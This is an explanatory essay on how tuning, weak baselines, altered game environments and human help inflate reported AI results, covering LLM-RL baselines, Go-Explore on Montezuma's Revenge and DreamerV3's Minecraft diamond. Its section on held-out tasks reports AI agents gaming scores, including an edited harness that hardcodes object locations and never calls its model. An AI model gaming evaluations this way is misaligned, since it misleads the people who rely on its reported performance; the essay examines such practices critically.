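They also used the formula to estimate how much tuning a published score would take. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, random search would need about 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor, before its expected best score matched the published one. The original paper did not describe its tuning, which Dodge and colleagues suspect combined experience with extensive search. Such omissions were common. Of 50 papers they sampled from a 2018 conference, 74% gave at least some of the winning settings, and only 10% gave the number of trials.

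The formula is only a rough guide for hand-tuned systems, because it assumes that trials are random and independent, while people tuning by hand use each result to choose the next setting. It also can't predict scores higher than the best one already seen.

### The neglected baseline

A milestone defined as a fixed threshold, such as 80% on some test, needs no baseline. But many announcements claim an improvement, for example that a new training method teaches a model to reason. An improvement is the difference between two scores, so a baseline score that is 10 points too low inflates it as much as a new score that is 10 points too high. Researchers can neglect a baseline unintentionally, because they spend months tuning their own method but may run the old one with its default settings.

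Melis and colleagues showed how much tuning could matter in language modelling. The standard design at the time was the LSTM, a type of neural network from 1997, and newer designs had scored better than it on a test called Penn Treebank. The researchers tuned the old and new designs with the same tool, running about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

| Design | Best earlier perplexity | After the same kind of tuning |
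|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network (2016) | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search (2016) | 62.4 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), a parallel study, reached 57.3 with another well-tuned LSTM. On a third dataset, the designs came out nearly level. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned that network thoroughly. They call such tuning almost unavoidable when developing a new model.

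A similar dispute arose in 2025 over reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a language model practises on problems, mostly mathematical, whose answers a program can check. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers. They compared each paper's score for the model before this training with the score the model's developer had published, or with the standardised re-tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the original model. In several cases, the model scored lower after the training than the original did when properly tested.

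One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and tested it on 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and rewarding answers at random added 21.4. In the re-tests, however, the untrained model scored 64.3%, and measured from that baseline the gains would be about 14 and 6 points. Chandak and colleagues, who made the comparison, suggest several ordinary causes for low baselines, including badly chosen sampling settings, limits on answer length and programs that fail to find an answer in the model's text.

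This subtraction uses scores from two different test set-ups, which is a serious weakness. A better set-up might have raised the trained model's score by 15 points too, in which case the original gain would stand. Chandak and colleagues did not re-test the trained models, so their comparison alone can't settle the matter.

In their appendix, Shao and colleagues tried five prompts on the untrained model, and its score ranged from 49.4% to 68.8%. The highest score came from a prompt of meaningless placeholder text ("Lorem ipsum…"). They then trained the model under each prompt. Under three of them, it started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% but finished at a similar level. Better prompts therefore seem to shrink the gain from training, because they raise the starting score but not the final one. The 29-point gain from correct rewards would be about 15 points with the best of those three prompts.

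Shao and colleagues disclosed the sensitivity to prompts in the body of the paper, and the Spurious Rewards team publicised it in a separate post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. It also fits their thesis that training brings out abilities the model already has. But the abstract gives 21.4 and 29.1 without mentioning the prompt, as does the later conference version of *Spurious Rewards*. It is still unclear why random rewards help at all. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations, one of which is that the model had seen the test problems before.

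A cleaner way to test for a neglected baseline is to score both models' answers in the same way. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) did this for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Public scoring programs often look for the answer inside a box, a piece of formatting that the trained models used far more than the untrained ones. With those programs, training appeared to add an average of 22.5 points on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. With a program that also read answers in plain text, the gain fell to 4.0 points, so 82% of the original gain came from where the models wrote their answers. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another recipe, almost none of the gain came from this. Lyu used new prompts and did not reproduce any published evaluation, so the 82% is evidence of how a baseline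 can look too weak, but it can't be used to correct any particular paper.

### Tuned gains on held-out tasks

Several studies from 2026 compare the gain on the score used for tuning with the gain on new tasks. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote 17 prompts. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the questions used for tuning and 5.2 points, about two-thirds as much, on held-out questions. In *Scientist World* (2026), AI agents tried to beat published research methods. In 8% of runs that improved an existing method and 5% of runs that designed a new one, the agent's method showed a gain during the search but a loss on held-out data.

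Other gains disappear on data that wasn't used for tuning. An appendix to *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, the agent's average error on the six models it could tune on fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

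The effect of tuning depends heavily on how much data the tuner has. For a yes-or-no score near 50%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 24 items and 0.7 with 5,000. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes tuning on 24 tasks and attributes the smaller gain on 500 held-out tasks mainly to that small sample.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) report in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that ordinary tuning does little harm when validation sets are large. They had AI agents develop models on eight datasets, using validation sets of at least 5,000 examples. Another program compressed each winning approach into a prompt of at most 64 tokens. Fresh agents with no access to the validation data then tried to reproduce the results from these prompts, and largely succeeded. Such short prompts have little room for the quirks of thousands of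 examples, so the original gains must have been mostly real. But when the researchers gave the agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one in 38 of 102 cases.

Large losses also appear when a tuner can rewrite a system's code. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that repeatedly edit a language model's harness, the code around the model, to raise its score on a fixed set of tasks. The gain was statistically significant in 21 of 25 combinations of model, test and editing method. To find its source, they disabled shortcuts that fitted only that benchmark, and separately gave the original harness as much computing power as the new one. On average, shortcuts explained at least 54% of the gain and extra computing 14%. In one simulation of household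 chores, the edited harness scored 100% without ever calling the language model, because it had become a 503-line program with a built-in table of where to look for objects such as tomatoes and soap.

Some of the remaining third of the gain is not real improvement either. In five of the 21 combinations, the edited harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks, and in two of those five the analysis had found neither shortcuts nor extra computing. Ding and colleagues also warn that held-out tasks can fail to reveal a shortcut when they come from the same benchmark and follow the same patterns. For example, the program that never called its model was not among the five that did worse.

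Deciding when to stop is also a form of tuning. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose training data for small language models over five rounds, then tested the resulting models on benchmarks the agents had never seen. For one agent and model, the average change over five subjects was −0.7 points after the last round, +1.7 for the round that had scored best during tuning, and +2.8 when the best round on the held-out test was chosen separately for each subject. Wang and colleagues report all three figures and point out that the last describes no single usable model, but a less careful team could have published only the +2.8.

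### A catalogue of questionable practices

One published catalogue lists 44 questionable practices in machine learning, meaning practices that can mislead but fall short of fraud. It sorts most of them into three families:

- Contamination is any influence of test items on a system's development. It includes training on the test questions, but also tuning further after seeing the test score.
- Cherrypicking is choosing runs, prompts, benchmarks or rivals after seeing how they score. Giving a baseline less tuning than the new method belongs here.
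- Misreporting covers misleading descriptions, such as a single score with no margin of error, an understated model size or a claim about "reasoning" in general that rests on one narrow test.

Some other practices, such as using a benchmark with known errors, make the rest worse. The catalogue also lists ways of preventing outsiders from checking a result, such as withholding the test settings. It classifies undertuning a baseline as plausibly accidental, but choosing a weak baseline as deliberate.

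The researchers who compiled it say that they do not measure how common the practices are or how much these practices change results, and they do not claim that most reported performance is spurious. Dodge and colleagues counted papers that left out the number of trials, but many of those papers may have compared their methods fairly, so their survey doesn't measure these things either.

### When tuning is legitimate

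Tuning is ordinary engineering, and a badly configured system is poor evidence of what a technology can do. Even Hochlehnert and colleagues, who are among the stronger critics of inflated results, recommend testing each model at its own best sampling settings. A ban on tuning would lead to false reports that systems had failed to reach a milestone.

The tuning budget has to be part of the claim, because someone who wants to use a method on a new problem needs to know whether it takes two trials or 1,500 to work well. Dodge and colleagues point out that unequal budgets do not invalidate every comparison. If the method with less tuning wins, more tuning would only extend its lead. But when the winner had the larger budget, readers can't tell whether the method or the budget explains the result.

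Giving each method the same number of trials does not guarantee a fair comparison, because one trial may take far more compute than another, and years of experience may already have narrowed the range of sensible settings for an older method. Since no simple rule equalizes tuning effort, Dodge and colleagues ask researchers to report the range of settings, the number of trials and how they chose among those settings.

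A reliability claim is sound even after heavy tuning if the rate is measured on a fresh held-out test. Tuning is a bigger problem for claims about learning. If the makers of an Atari 100k agent tried 50 settings on the same games, the final agent would still have practiced each game for only about two hours, but its settings would have been chosen using about 100 hours of practice per game.

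## Changing the environment: Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft

A team can also raise a system's score by changing the task. An environment change is any difference between the version of a task that a system trained or played on and the version people have in mind when they hear that it succeeded. Nearly every video game experiment involves a few, because designers made these games for people, and a program needs another way to see the screen and press the buttons.

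Some changes to an environment remove only an incidental feature of the interface. For example, a chess program that receives its opponent's moves as text instead of looking at a board is still playing chess. Other changes remove part of the difficulty that made the task a milestone, such as letting the program take back bad moves. Each kind of change can have either effect.

| What changes | Removes an accident of the interface | Removes part of the difficulty |
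|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixing a bug that freezes the game | Giving the player extra lives |
| Actions | Pressing buttons through software | Adding one command that performs a skilled sequence |
| Observations | Shrinking the picture to save computing power | Showing the player rooms it has not yet found |
| Rewards | Rescaling the points | Adding points along the route to a distant goal |
| Randomness | Fixing the seed to repeat an experiment | Making every game identical, so that a memorised list of moves works |
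| Time limits | Ending a game that has got stuck | Allowing ten hours for a task meant to take one |
| Saved states | Resuming a run after a computer crash | Restarting just before a hard jump until it succeeds |

Real cases are seldom this clear. How much a change matters depends largely on what the task was supposed to measure. Slowing a game down would ruin a test of reflexes but hardly affect a test of planning. Researchers can test a change's effect by running the finished system without it to see how far the score falls, or by giving the same change to older systems. If the older systems still fail, the change alone does not explain the success.

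A change that applies only in training can undermine a learning claim but not a reliability claim.

### Games that never vary

Researchers usually run Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play dozens of games written for a 1970s console. The console had no source of random numbers, so in almost every game the same button presses lead to the same result. A program can therefore score well by memorising a list of moves and ignoring the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a program called the Brute, which records every sequence of moves it has tried, repeats the best one and occasionally makes a random change. In an earlier test by some of the same researchers, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

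Machado and colleagues proposed "sticky actions" to defeat this kind of memorisation. At every frame, the game ignores the player's new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one. The chance that a new action is delayed by exactly k frames is 0.25^k × 0.75, so the average delay is a third of a frame. At 60 frames a second, that is less than 6 milliseconds, too short for most people to notice. But if a memorised list contains 100 changes of action, the chance that they all take effect on time is 0.75^100, or about one in three trillion.

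With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 1,432 to 148 on Space Invaders and from 6,909 to 308 on Asterix. DQN, a neural network that chooses its moves based on the screen image, went from 673 to 687 on Space Invaders and from 3,501 to 3,123 on Asterix. The delays therefore removed most of what the Brute had gained from predictability but had little effect on a program that responds to the screen.

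The usual safeguard before then was to make the agent wait for a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start of each test game. This produces only 31 different openings, after which the game is as predictable as before. Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still do well under this rule and that in one game, Freeway, the wait has no effect. They recommend sticky actions for both training and testing.

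### Two other Atari conventions

Researchers also disagreed about whether to tell the agent when it loses a life and whether to hide joystick actions that do nothing in a particular game. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, measured the combined effect of these choices and sticky actions on Rainbow, a leading algorithm of the time. Under the conditions its inventors used, Rainbow's median score across games was 4.20% of the human world record. With sticky actions, no warning about lost lives and all 18 joystick actions available, it was 2.61%. That drop is nearly as large as the difference between Rainbow and the older DQN when both were trained under the same rules. The comparison is rough, because Toromanoff and colleagues used their own version of Rainbow and ran only one seed on most games.

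Time limits can matter even more. In games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to its playing time, and a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. Across 58 games, Rainbow averaged 14.9% of the world record with 5 minutes per game, 17.1% with 30 minutes and 24.5% with no limit. It beat the record in zero, one and three games, respectively.

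Researchers also chose which human scores to compare their agents with. Most papers that reported "superhuman" play used the scores of a human tester, but on the median game the world record is about 44 times as far above random play as that tester's score. People set those records over several hours, so Toromanoff and colleagues argue that a fair comparison with them requires lifting the time limit. Lifting it raises the agent's score but also makes the comparison fairer.

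### How Go-Explore solved Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs through rooms full of traps, collecting keys and treasure. The first of its three distinct levels has 24 rooms. The game became a famous test of exploration because a player may need hundreds of precise moves between rewards. Most learning algorithms never left the first room. In late 2018, the best average score was 11,347.

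On 26 November 2018, a team at Uber announced a far better result. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) described a method with two phases.

In the exploration phase, the program groups similar game situations into "cells" and keeps an archive of the cells it has reached, with the best route it has found to each. It repeatedly picks a cell, returns to it and tries random moves. If it finds a new cell or a better route to an old one, it updates the archive. To return to a cell, the program reloads a saved copy of the game instead of starting again. This phase uses no neural network.

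The routes from this phase are lists of moves, which fail if anything in the game changes slightly. In the second phase, which the team calls robustification, a neural network learns to play from the screen, using the best routes as demonstrations. It starts near the end of a route and practises until it scores at least as well as the demonstration, then starts a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning. The network cannot reload anything during the final test.

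Reloading makes exploration easier. If the way to an unexplored room passes 20 hazards and an agent survives each one 90% of the time, it will reach the room in only 12% of its attempts (0.9^20), while a program that reloads gets there every time. But in a perfectly predictable game, replaying the recorded moves would also work every time. Lehman and colleagues say that reloading let them solve the first level 45 times faster than replaying. Making the training game predictable was therefore the more important change, and reloading mainly saved computing time.

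The team ran two versions. One defined its cells by shrinking the screen to an 11-by-8-pixel greyscale image, which requires no knowledge of the game. Its networks averaged 35,410 points, slightly more than the human expert average of 34,900. The other version used short, hand-written programs to read the character's position, the room, the level and the number of keys from the screen. Its networks averaged 469,209 points and 29 completed levels. The team considered the game solved because the levels after the third are nearly identical to the third.

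The word "solved" was justified only for the version that used game-specific knowledge. The announcement opened with that version's scores, "over 2,000,000" at best and over 400,000 on average, and stated a few paragraphs later that these scores relied on such knowledge. Lehman and colleagues also disclosed that they had lengthened the time limit to see how far the best networks could get. The best score was well above the human world record of 1,219,200.

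### The same game with sticky actions

The team had tested with the older safeguard, a random wait at the start. Many readers objected, and on 3 December the researchers added a note saying they had been unaware of a shift towards sticky actions. By then they had tested the same networks with sticky actions, and nine days later they reported results for networks retrained to handle them. The team's later papers reported even higher scores.

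| Conditions | Without game-specific knowledge | With game-specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random wait only (November 2018) | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Same networks, sticky actions in the test | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| Networks retrained with sticky actions (December 2018) | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| 2019 paper | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| 2021 paper | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |

Sticky actions cut the first score by 45% and the second by 85%. The second may have fallen further because its games were longer. Suppose an agent completes each level with probability s and stops at its first failure. It then completes s/(1 − s) levels on average, so an average of 29 levels implies an s of about 97%. If points are proportional to levels, 72,543 points correspond to about 4.5 levels and an s of 82%. A moderate drop in reliability at each level, from 97% to 82%, would therefore be enough to remove most of the score.

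Retraining restored nearly all of the first original score and 60% of the second. The November 2018 networks had relied heavily on the game being predictable, but the method could produce networks that did not. Even the weakest result in the table is well above the previous best of 11,347. The claim of a large advance was therefore correct, although the method did not match its original scores under the stricter test.

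*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), the first full paper on the method, also reports a choice that lowered the method's scores. The program had found a bug that let it stay in a treasure room indefinitely, collecting gems worth 1,000 points each. Of the 57 exploration runs that finished the first level without game-specific knowledge, 51 used this bug in their best route. The researchers removed those routes before training the networks. They also retested the best saved version of each network before reporting its score, which removes the effect of luck in choosing that version.

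The claim to have beaten the human record also became stronger. In 2018, it depended on the best networks and a longer time limit. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2021), the version of the work published in *Nature*, reports that the average score with game-specific knowledge exceeded the record within the standard limit of 400,000 frames, or just under two hours. With the limit removed, one agent often scored over 40 million in about 58 hours of play, so the score mostly reflected how long the agent was allowed to continue.

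### Whether training should be unpredictable

Adding sticky actions to the test did not settle the argument, because Go-Explore had still explored a predictable game. In their December note, Lehman and colleagues asked whether a benchmark should require randomness in training or only in testing. They argued that for many practical problems, such as teaching a robot to find survivors after a disaster, engineers have a simulator that they can make predictable. They said that how the robot learned should not matter if the finished robot is reliable. They accepted that some systems must learn in the real world, where nobody can reload a saved state, and suggested a separate benchmark for each case.

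Toromanoff and colleagues considered this argument and decided to require the same conditions in training and testing, which they thought was closer to realistic tasks. Machado and colleagues had recommended this a year before Go-Explore. Lehman and colleagues replied that few people had asked what kind of problem the game was meant to represent. They acknowledged that if training had to be unpredictable, another method, Random Network Distillation, held the record.

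Both sides have a good case, because they want the game to measure different things. Someone who needs a reliable controller, and has a simulator, loses nothing if the game behaved predictably during training. But researchers had adopted Montezuma's Revenge largely to compare ways of exploring, and exploration is much easier for a program that can return perfectly to any earlier point, as Go-Explore could and its rivals could not. Anyone who writes a forecasting question using the game has to specify in the rules whether such training conditions are allowed.

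The 2021 paper partly answers the objection. In one version of Go-Explore, a neural network learned to return to earlier cells without reloading, in a game that was unpredictable throughout training. With game-specific knowledge, it averaged 97,728 points, about one-eighteenth of the reloading version's score, although scores were still rising when the run ended. That average was also more than eight times the previous best under sticky actions, 11,618, so reloading does not explain all of the method's advantage.

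In the same paper, Ecoffet and colleagues excluded earlier results from their comparison if the tests had used only random waits. They wrote that Agent57, a rival system that had also reached human level on every Atari game, had done so under easier conditions that fell short of community standards. The rule was reasonable for comparing test scores, but the standard they cited, from Machado and colleagues, also called for sticky actions in training, and the highest-scoring version of Go-Explore was trained without them.

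The reliability claim is well supported. Go-Explore produced networks that play through all three levels under random delays, after exploring a predictable copy of the game using hand-written descriptions of progress. The networks trained without game-specific knowledge reliably finished only the first level, so the 2018 results did not show that an AI had learned to complete the whole game from the screen alone. The 97,728-point result resolves the objection about reloading, but it also depended on game-specific knowledge.

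### The Minecraft diamond

Minecraft players explore a randomly generated world made of blocks, which they break to gather materials for tools. To get a diamond, a player usually has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, smelt iron for a third and then find a diamond deep underground. Researchers had run competitions on this task for several years. The successful programs had learned from human play or from a planned sequence of easier tasks, called a curriculum.

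*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3 as the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or curricula. DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts what will happen after each action, then practises inside those predictions. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, and the abstract of that version adds "to our knowledge" to the claim.

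The team built its version of the task on MineRL, the software used in the competitions. An appendix to the 2023 paper describes how the task differed from ordinary Minecraft and, in some respects, from MineRL's own version.

| Feature of the task | Reason for it | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks break up to 100 times faster | An agent that varies its actions almost never holds a key long enough | Breaking blocks, and fitting the task into the time allowed |
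| Single commands for crafting | MineRL already offered them | Making items without arranging materials in a menu |
| A flat list of 25 actions | MineRL leaves the choice to the user | Choosing actions, since most of the game's 379 recipes are left out |
| The jump key stays down for 200 milliseconds | One step is too short to trigger a jump | Jumping |
| The game continues after diamond ore breaks | The original often ended before the agent could pick up the diamond | Getting credit for a diamond already mined |
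| The agent sees the highest number of each item it has held | It shows which milestones the agent has reached | Remembering its progress |
| A reward for each of 12 milestones | The competition used the same milestones | Finding the route to the diamond |

Holding the jump key down and removing the early ending fixed faults that the team found when people played the game. A person would hold the key long enough without thinking, and an episode that ends before the agent can pick up the diamond is not a useful test. The crafting commands and the record of items each remove a small skill that human players have to learn, although a person could keep such a record with pencil and paper.

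Faster block breaking is harder to judge. In the ordinary game, a player sometimes has to hold a key for hundreds of time steps, and releasing it even briefly loses all progress on that block. Suppose a block takes 200 steps to break and the agent has a 95% chance of continuing to hit it at each step. Its chance of breaking the block without interruption is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,000. If the block takes two steps, the chance is 90%. People can easily hold down a key, so this obstacle comes from the way the agent chooses its actions, 20 times a second.

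But the change also saves time. At 20 steps a second, breaking 100 such blocks would take almost 17 minutes of an episode that lasts at most 30. With the change it takes 10 seconds, and the agent can spend the time saved searching. Faster breaking therefore removes some of the task's real difficulty along with an artifact of the interface. The team could have separated these effects by letting the agent commit to holding a key without shortening the breaking time. Hafner and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, in which the agent learns how long to repeat each action.

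### Twelve rewards on the way

The milestones are a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and the diamond. The agent gets one point the first time it obtains each of them in an episode. (It also gains or loses a hundredth of a point for each heart of health.)

These rewards divide one long search into 12 shorter ones. If only the diamond earned a point, an agent acting at random would have to complete the entire chain by luck before it learned anything. With the milestones, it learns early that logs are valuable, then planks, then sticks. It still has to discover how to get each item, and that it needs more than one of some items. Twelve rewards in a 30-minute episode are few by the field's usual standards, and the team calls them "sparse".

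The phrase "without curricula" is accurate in its usual sense, because the agent faced the full task from the first episode. But people had worked out which items lead to a diamond and attached a reward to each. In Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, Hafner says that Dreamer can improve "without a human having to tell it exactly what to do". That is true of the key presses, but the rewards guided the agent toward the items it needed to make. The article explains the rewards several paragraphs after the headline.

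### Every agent, one episode in 250

The choice of what to count affected how the result sounded more than any single change to the game did. In the 2023 version of the work, the team trained 40 agents for 100 million steps each. Of these, 24 found at least one diamond, and the 40 agents together found diamonds in 50 episodes. An episode lasts at most 36,000 steps, so the agents must have played at least 111,000 episodes and found diamonds in fewer than one in 2,000 of them.

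The results in the 2024 revision were much better. All ten agents found a diamond during training, but by the end their success rate was only 0.4% of episodes.

The figures "100% of agents" and "0.4% of episodes" come from the same experiment. If episodes are independent, an agent that succeeds in only 0.4% of them is very likely to find at least one diamond over a long run.

| Episodes | Longest possible playing time | Chance of at least one diamond |
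|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| 250 | about 5 days | 63% |
| 1,000 | about 21 days | 98% |

At that rate, the chance that ten agents would all find a diamond within 1,000 episodes each is 83%. A full training run contains at least 2,777 episodes, so every agent could easily succeed at least once despite a low success rate per episode. These figures are only illustrative because the real rate changed during training.

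The 100% is good evidence that the training method works with more than one lucky seed. By the usual 95% bound, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true share of successful agents as low as 74%, which is still high. But the 100% is of very little use for predicting how a trained agent will do in its next game, for which readers need the 0.4% success rate per game. Hafner and colleagues listed this low rate as a limitation in 2023, noting that human experts can typically find a diamond in every world.

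The time to the first diamond depends on the same kind of choice. The project's website shows a first diamond after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play. This matches the fastest of the 40 agents from 2023. Their median time was 74 million steps, or 42 days. Hafner told Scientific American that it took about nine days, presumably with the improved version. According to the magazine, expert players need 20 to 30 minutes.

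### Precedent and equal conditions

The team defends faster block breaking mainly on the grounds that earlier researchers had used it. Kanitscheider and colleagues did so in 2021, and the setting is a standard option in MineRL. This precedent is evidence that the team did not invent the change to rescue its own result, but it doesn't show that the change is harmless, because the earlier researchers may have made the task easier too. The team also used DreamerV3's default settings for Minecraft, and Hafner told Scientific American that the diamond test was an afterthought, so the result owes little to tuning on this game.

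Comparing algorithms under equal conditions is a better defence. The later versions of the work compare Dreamer with other learning algorithms on the diamond task, and none of the others found a diamond. If they all played the same modified game, as the comparison implies, the modifications cannot explain why only Dreamer succeeded. This supports the claim that Dreamer is the better algorithm, but it does not show whether Dreamer could find a diamond in the ordinary game, because every algorithm had the same help.

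The comparison with VPT, an earlier system that learned from human play, lacks this protection. VPT found diamonds in 2.5% of episodes after training on 720 graphics processors for nine days, or 6,480 processor-days. Hafner and colleagues compared this with the 17 processor-days that DreamerV3 needed. But VPT used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, without DreamerV3's crafting commands, so the difference in compute reflects DreamerV3's easier interface as well as its better algorithm. VPT's success rate was also about six times as high as DreamerV3's 0.4%.

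The claim that Dreamer was the first algorithm to collect diamonds without human data or a curriculum is sound if it also mentions the modified interface, faster block breaking and rewards for 12 milestones. The word "reliably" would accurately describe the training method, but not the agents it produced. Scientific American's subtitle, which credits Dreamer with "mastering Minecraft", is wrong whether it refers to the method or the agents, because collecting a diamond is one of many goals in the game and the agents failed to do it in 249 out of 250 episodes.

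*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, a later paper from the same group (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap), describes Dreamer 4 as the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from offline data, meaning recordings of play instead of its own attempts in the game. This is compatible with the claim for DreamerV3, which had no recordings to learn from. The headline "AI finds a diamond in Minecraft" would fit both systems, and VPT as well.

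## Demonstrations, prior knowledge and human help

The programs that found diamonds in Minecraft had very different kinds of human help. DreamerV3 trained by playing the game, without any recordings of human play. VPT learned from years of such recordings before it trained by playing, and Dreamer 4 learned from recordings alone.

### Kinds of help

Suppose a team wants a robot to find its way out of a maze. The team could give it a demonstration, which is a record of a person or another program doing the task. It could instead supply hand-written knowledge, such as a rule to keep following the left-hand wall. A shaped reward would give the robot points for each step nearer the exit, and a curriculum of easier tasks would start it in small mazes. Someone could also give live help during the attempt, for example by calling out when the robot takes a wrong turn.

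Such help usually doesn't undermine a possibility claim, but it may undermine a learning claim because it replaces part of the learning. A robot given a recording of the route through a maze only had to learn to follow that route, so it may get lost in another maze. Live help can weaken even the possibility claim, because nobody knows whether the robot could have got out without its helper.

### One recording of Montezuma's Revenge

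A short demonstration can replace a large amount of exploration. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, illustrate this with a toy problem in which an agent walks along a cliff. At each step, one action moves it forward and the other sends it over the edge, and the only reward is at the far end. In a 20-step walk, an agent acting at random reaches the end about once in a million attempts (1/2^20).

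If the agent has a recording of a successful walk, it can train backwards from the end, as Go-Explore later did with routes it had found without human players. The agent then has only one new step to learn at each stage, so training time grows with the square of the number of steps instead of doubling with each one. For 20 steps, training takes on the order of 400 moves instead of a million.

Salimans and Chen, who worked at OpenAI, trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge in the same way. They recorded a single game of about 15 minutes, in which they scored 71,500 points. They were novices, and reached that score with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. The agent practised in 1,024 copies of the game at once, starting near the end of the recording. The starting point moved earlier whenever at least 20% of the agent's attempts matched the recorded score from that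 point on.

The finished agent played from the beginning and scored 74,500. Its reward was the game score, so it did not just copy the recording. It picked up diamonds that the human players had missed and used a key that reappears after a while, which they hadn't known about.

Training took about 50 billion frames, or at least 26 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. The human recording was a tiny fraction of that, but the agent probably could not have succeeded without it. The best earlier method without demonstrations in Salimans and Chen's comparison had scored 6,600. Hours of human data are therefore a poor measure of how much the data helped.

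The researchers disclosed the demonstration in the paper's title. They showed that an agent can learn to match a recorded game if it can restart from any point in the recording, but not that it can explore the game for itself. The game had become a famous test because it required that kind of exploration.

The result was also fragile. The average score fell to 10,000 with sticky actions, which add random delays so that an agent cannot rely on memorised moves. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so the researchers could not measure how consistently the method worked across runs. They also could not get it to work on two other hard Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

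### Years of recorded Minecraft

Online videos of Minecraft show what players did but not which keys they pressed. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), OpenAI researchers therefore paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They trained one network on these recordings to infer a player's actions from video. They then used it to label some 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second network on the labelled video to predict what the player would do next.

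About $2,000 worth of paid play was reportedly enough to make use of the unlabelled video. That price covers only the labelled play. People on the internet supplied most of the demonstrations for free, so the $2,000 figure greatly understates how much human play the system learned from.

VPT found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, but only after further practice in the game. The network that had only watched videos did much worse, making sticks in 53% of episodes and seldom getting further when Hafner and colleagues tested it for their work on Dreamer 4. VPT therefore supports the claim that watching people play gives a system a useful start with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, and that practice can then take it to a diamond, but not that watching alone was enough.

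Dreamer 4 comes closer to learning from recordings alone. It learned from 2,541 hours of the paid players' games, including their key presses, and never practised in Minecraft. Like DreamerV3, it practised inside its own predictions of what would happen. It found diamonds in seven of 1,000 one-hour test episodes, a rate of 0.7% (95% confidence interval about 0.3% to 1.4%).

During the test, the agent also received a fixed sequence of prompts, written in advance, that guided it through the intermediate tasks on the way to the diamond. VPT had no such hand-written knowledge. The researchers gave the same kind of guidance to several rival agents that only imitated the recordings, and Dreamer 4 beat those too. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, against 11% for an imitator built on Gemma 3, a model that Google had already trained on text and images. The prompts therefore can't explain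 all of Dreamer 4's lead, although they were part of what it needed to find a diamond.

Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT. They count VPT's video as 270,000 hours, which gives a ratio of 106. Using the 70,000 hours that probably remained after filtering, the ratio is 28. An hour of video with recorded key presses contains more information than an hour without them, so either ratio exaggerates the difference in what the two systems had to learn from.

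Dreamer 4 can fairly be described as the "first to obtain diamonds purely from recordings" in Minecraft. It learned without practicing in the game, which is relevant to robots because their practice can be slow or dangerous. It would be false to say that it "learned Minecraft without human help", because the recordings show people playing.

### Practice puzzles for o3

Language models learn mostly from human writing, so requiring them to learn without any human examples is unrealistic. It is more useful to ask how closely the examples resemble the test.

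In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to test how well a system learns unfamiliar rules. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, OpenAI had trained this version on the puzzles' public training set.

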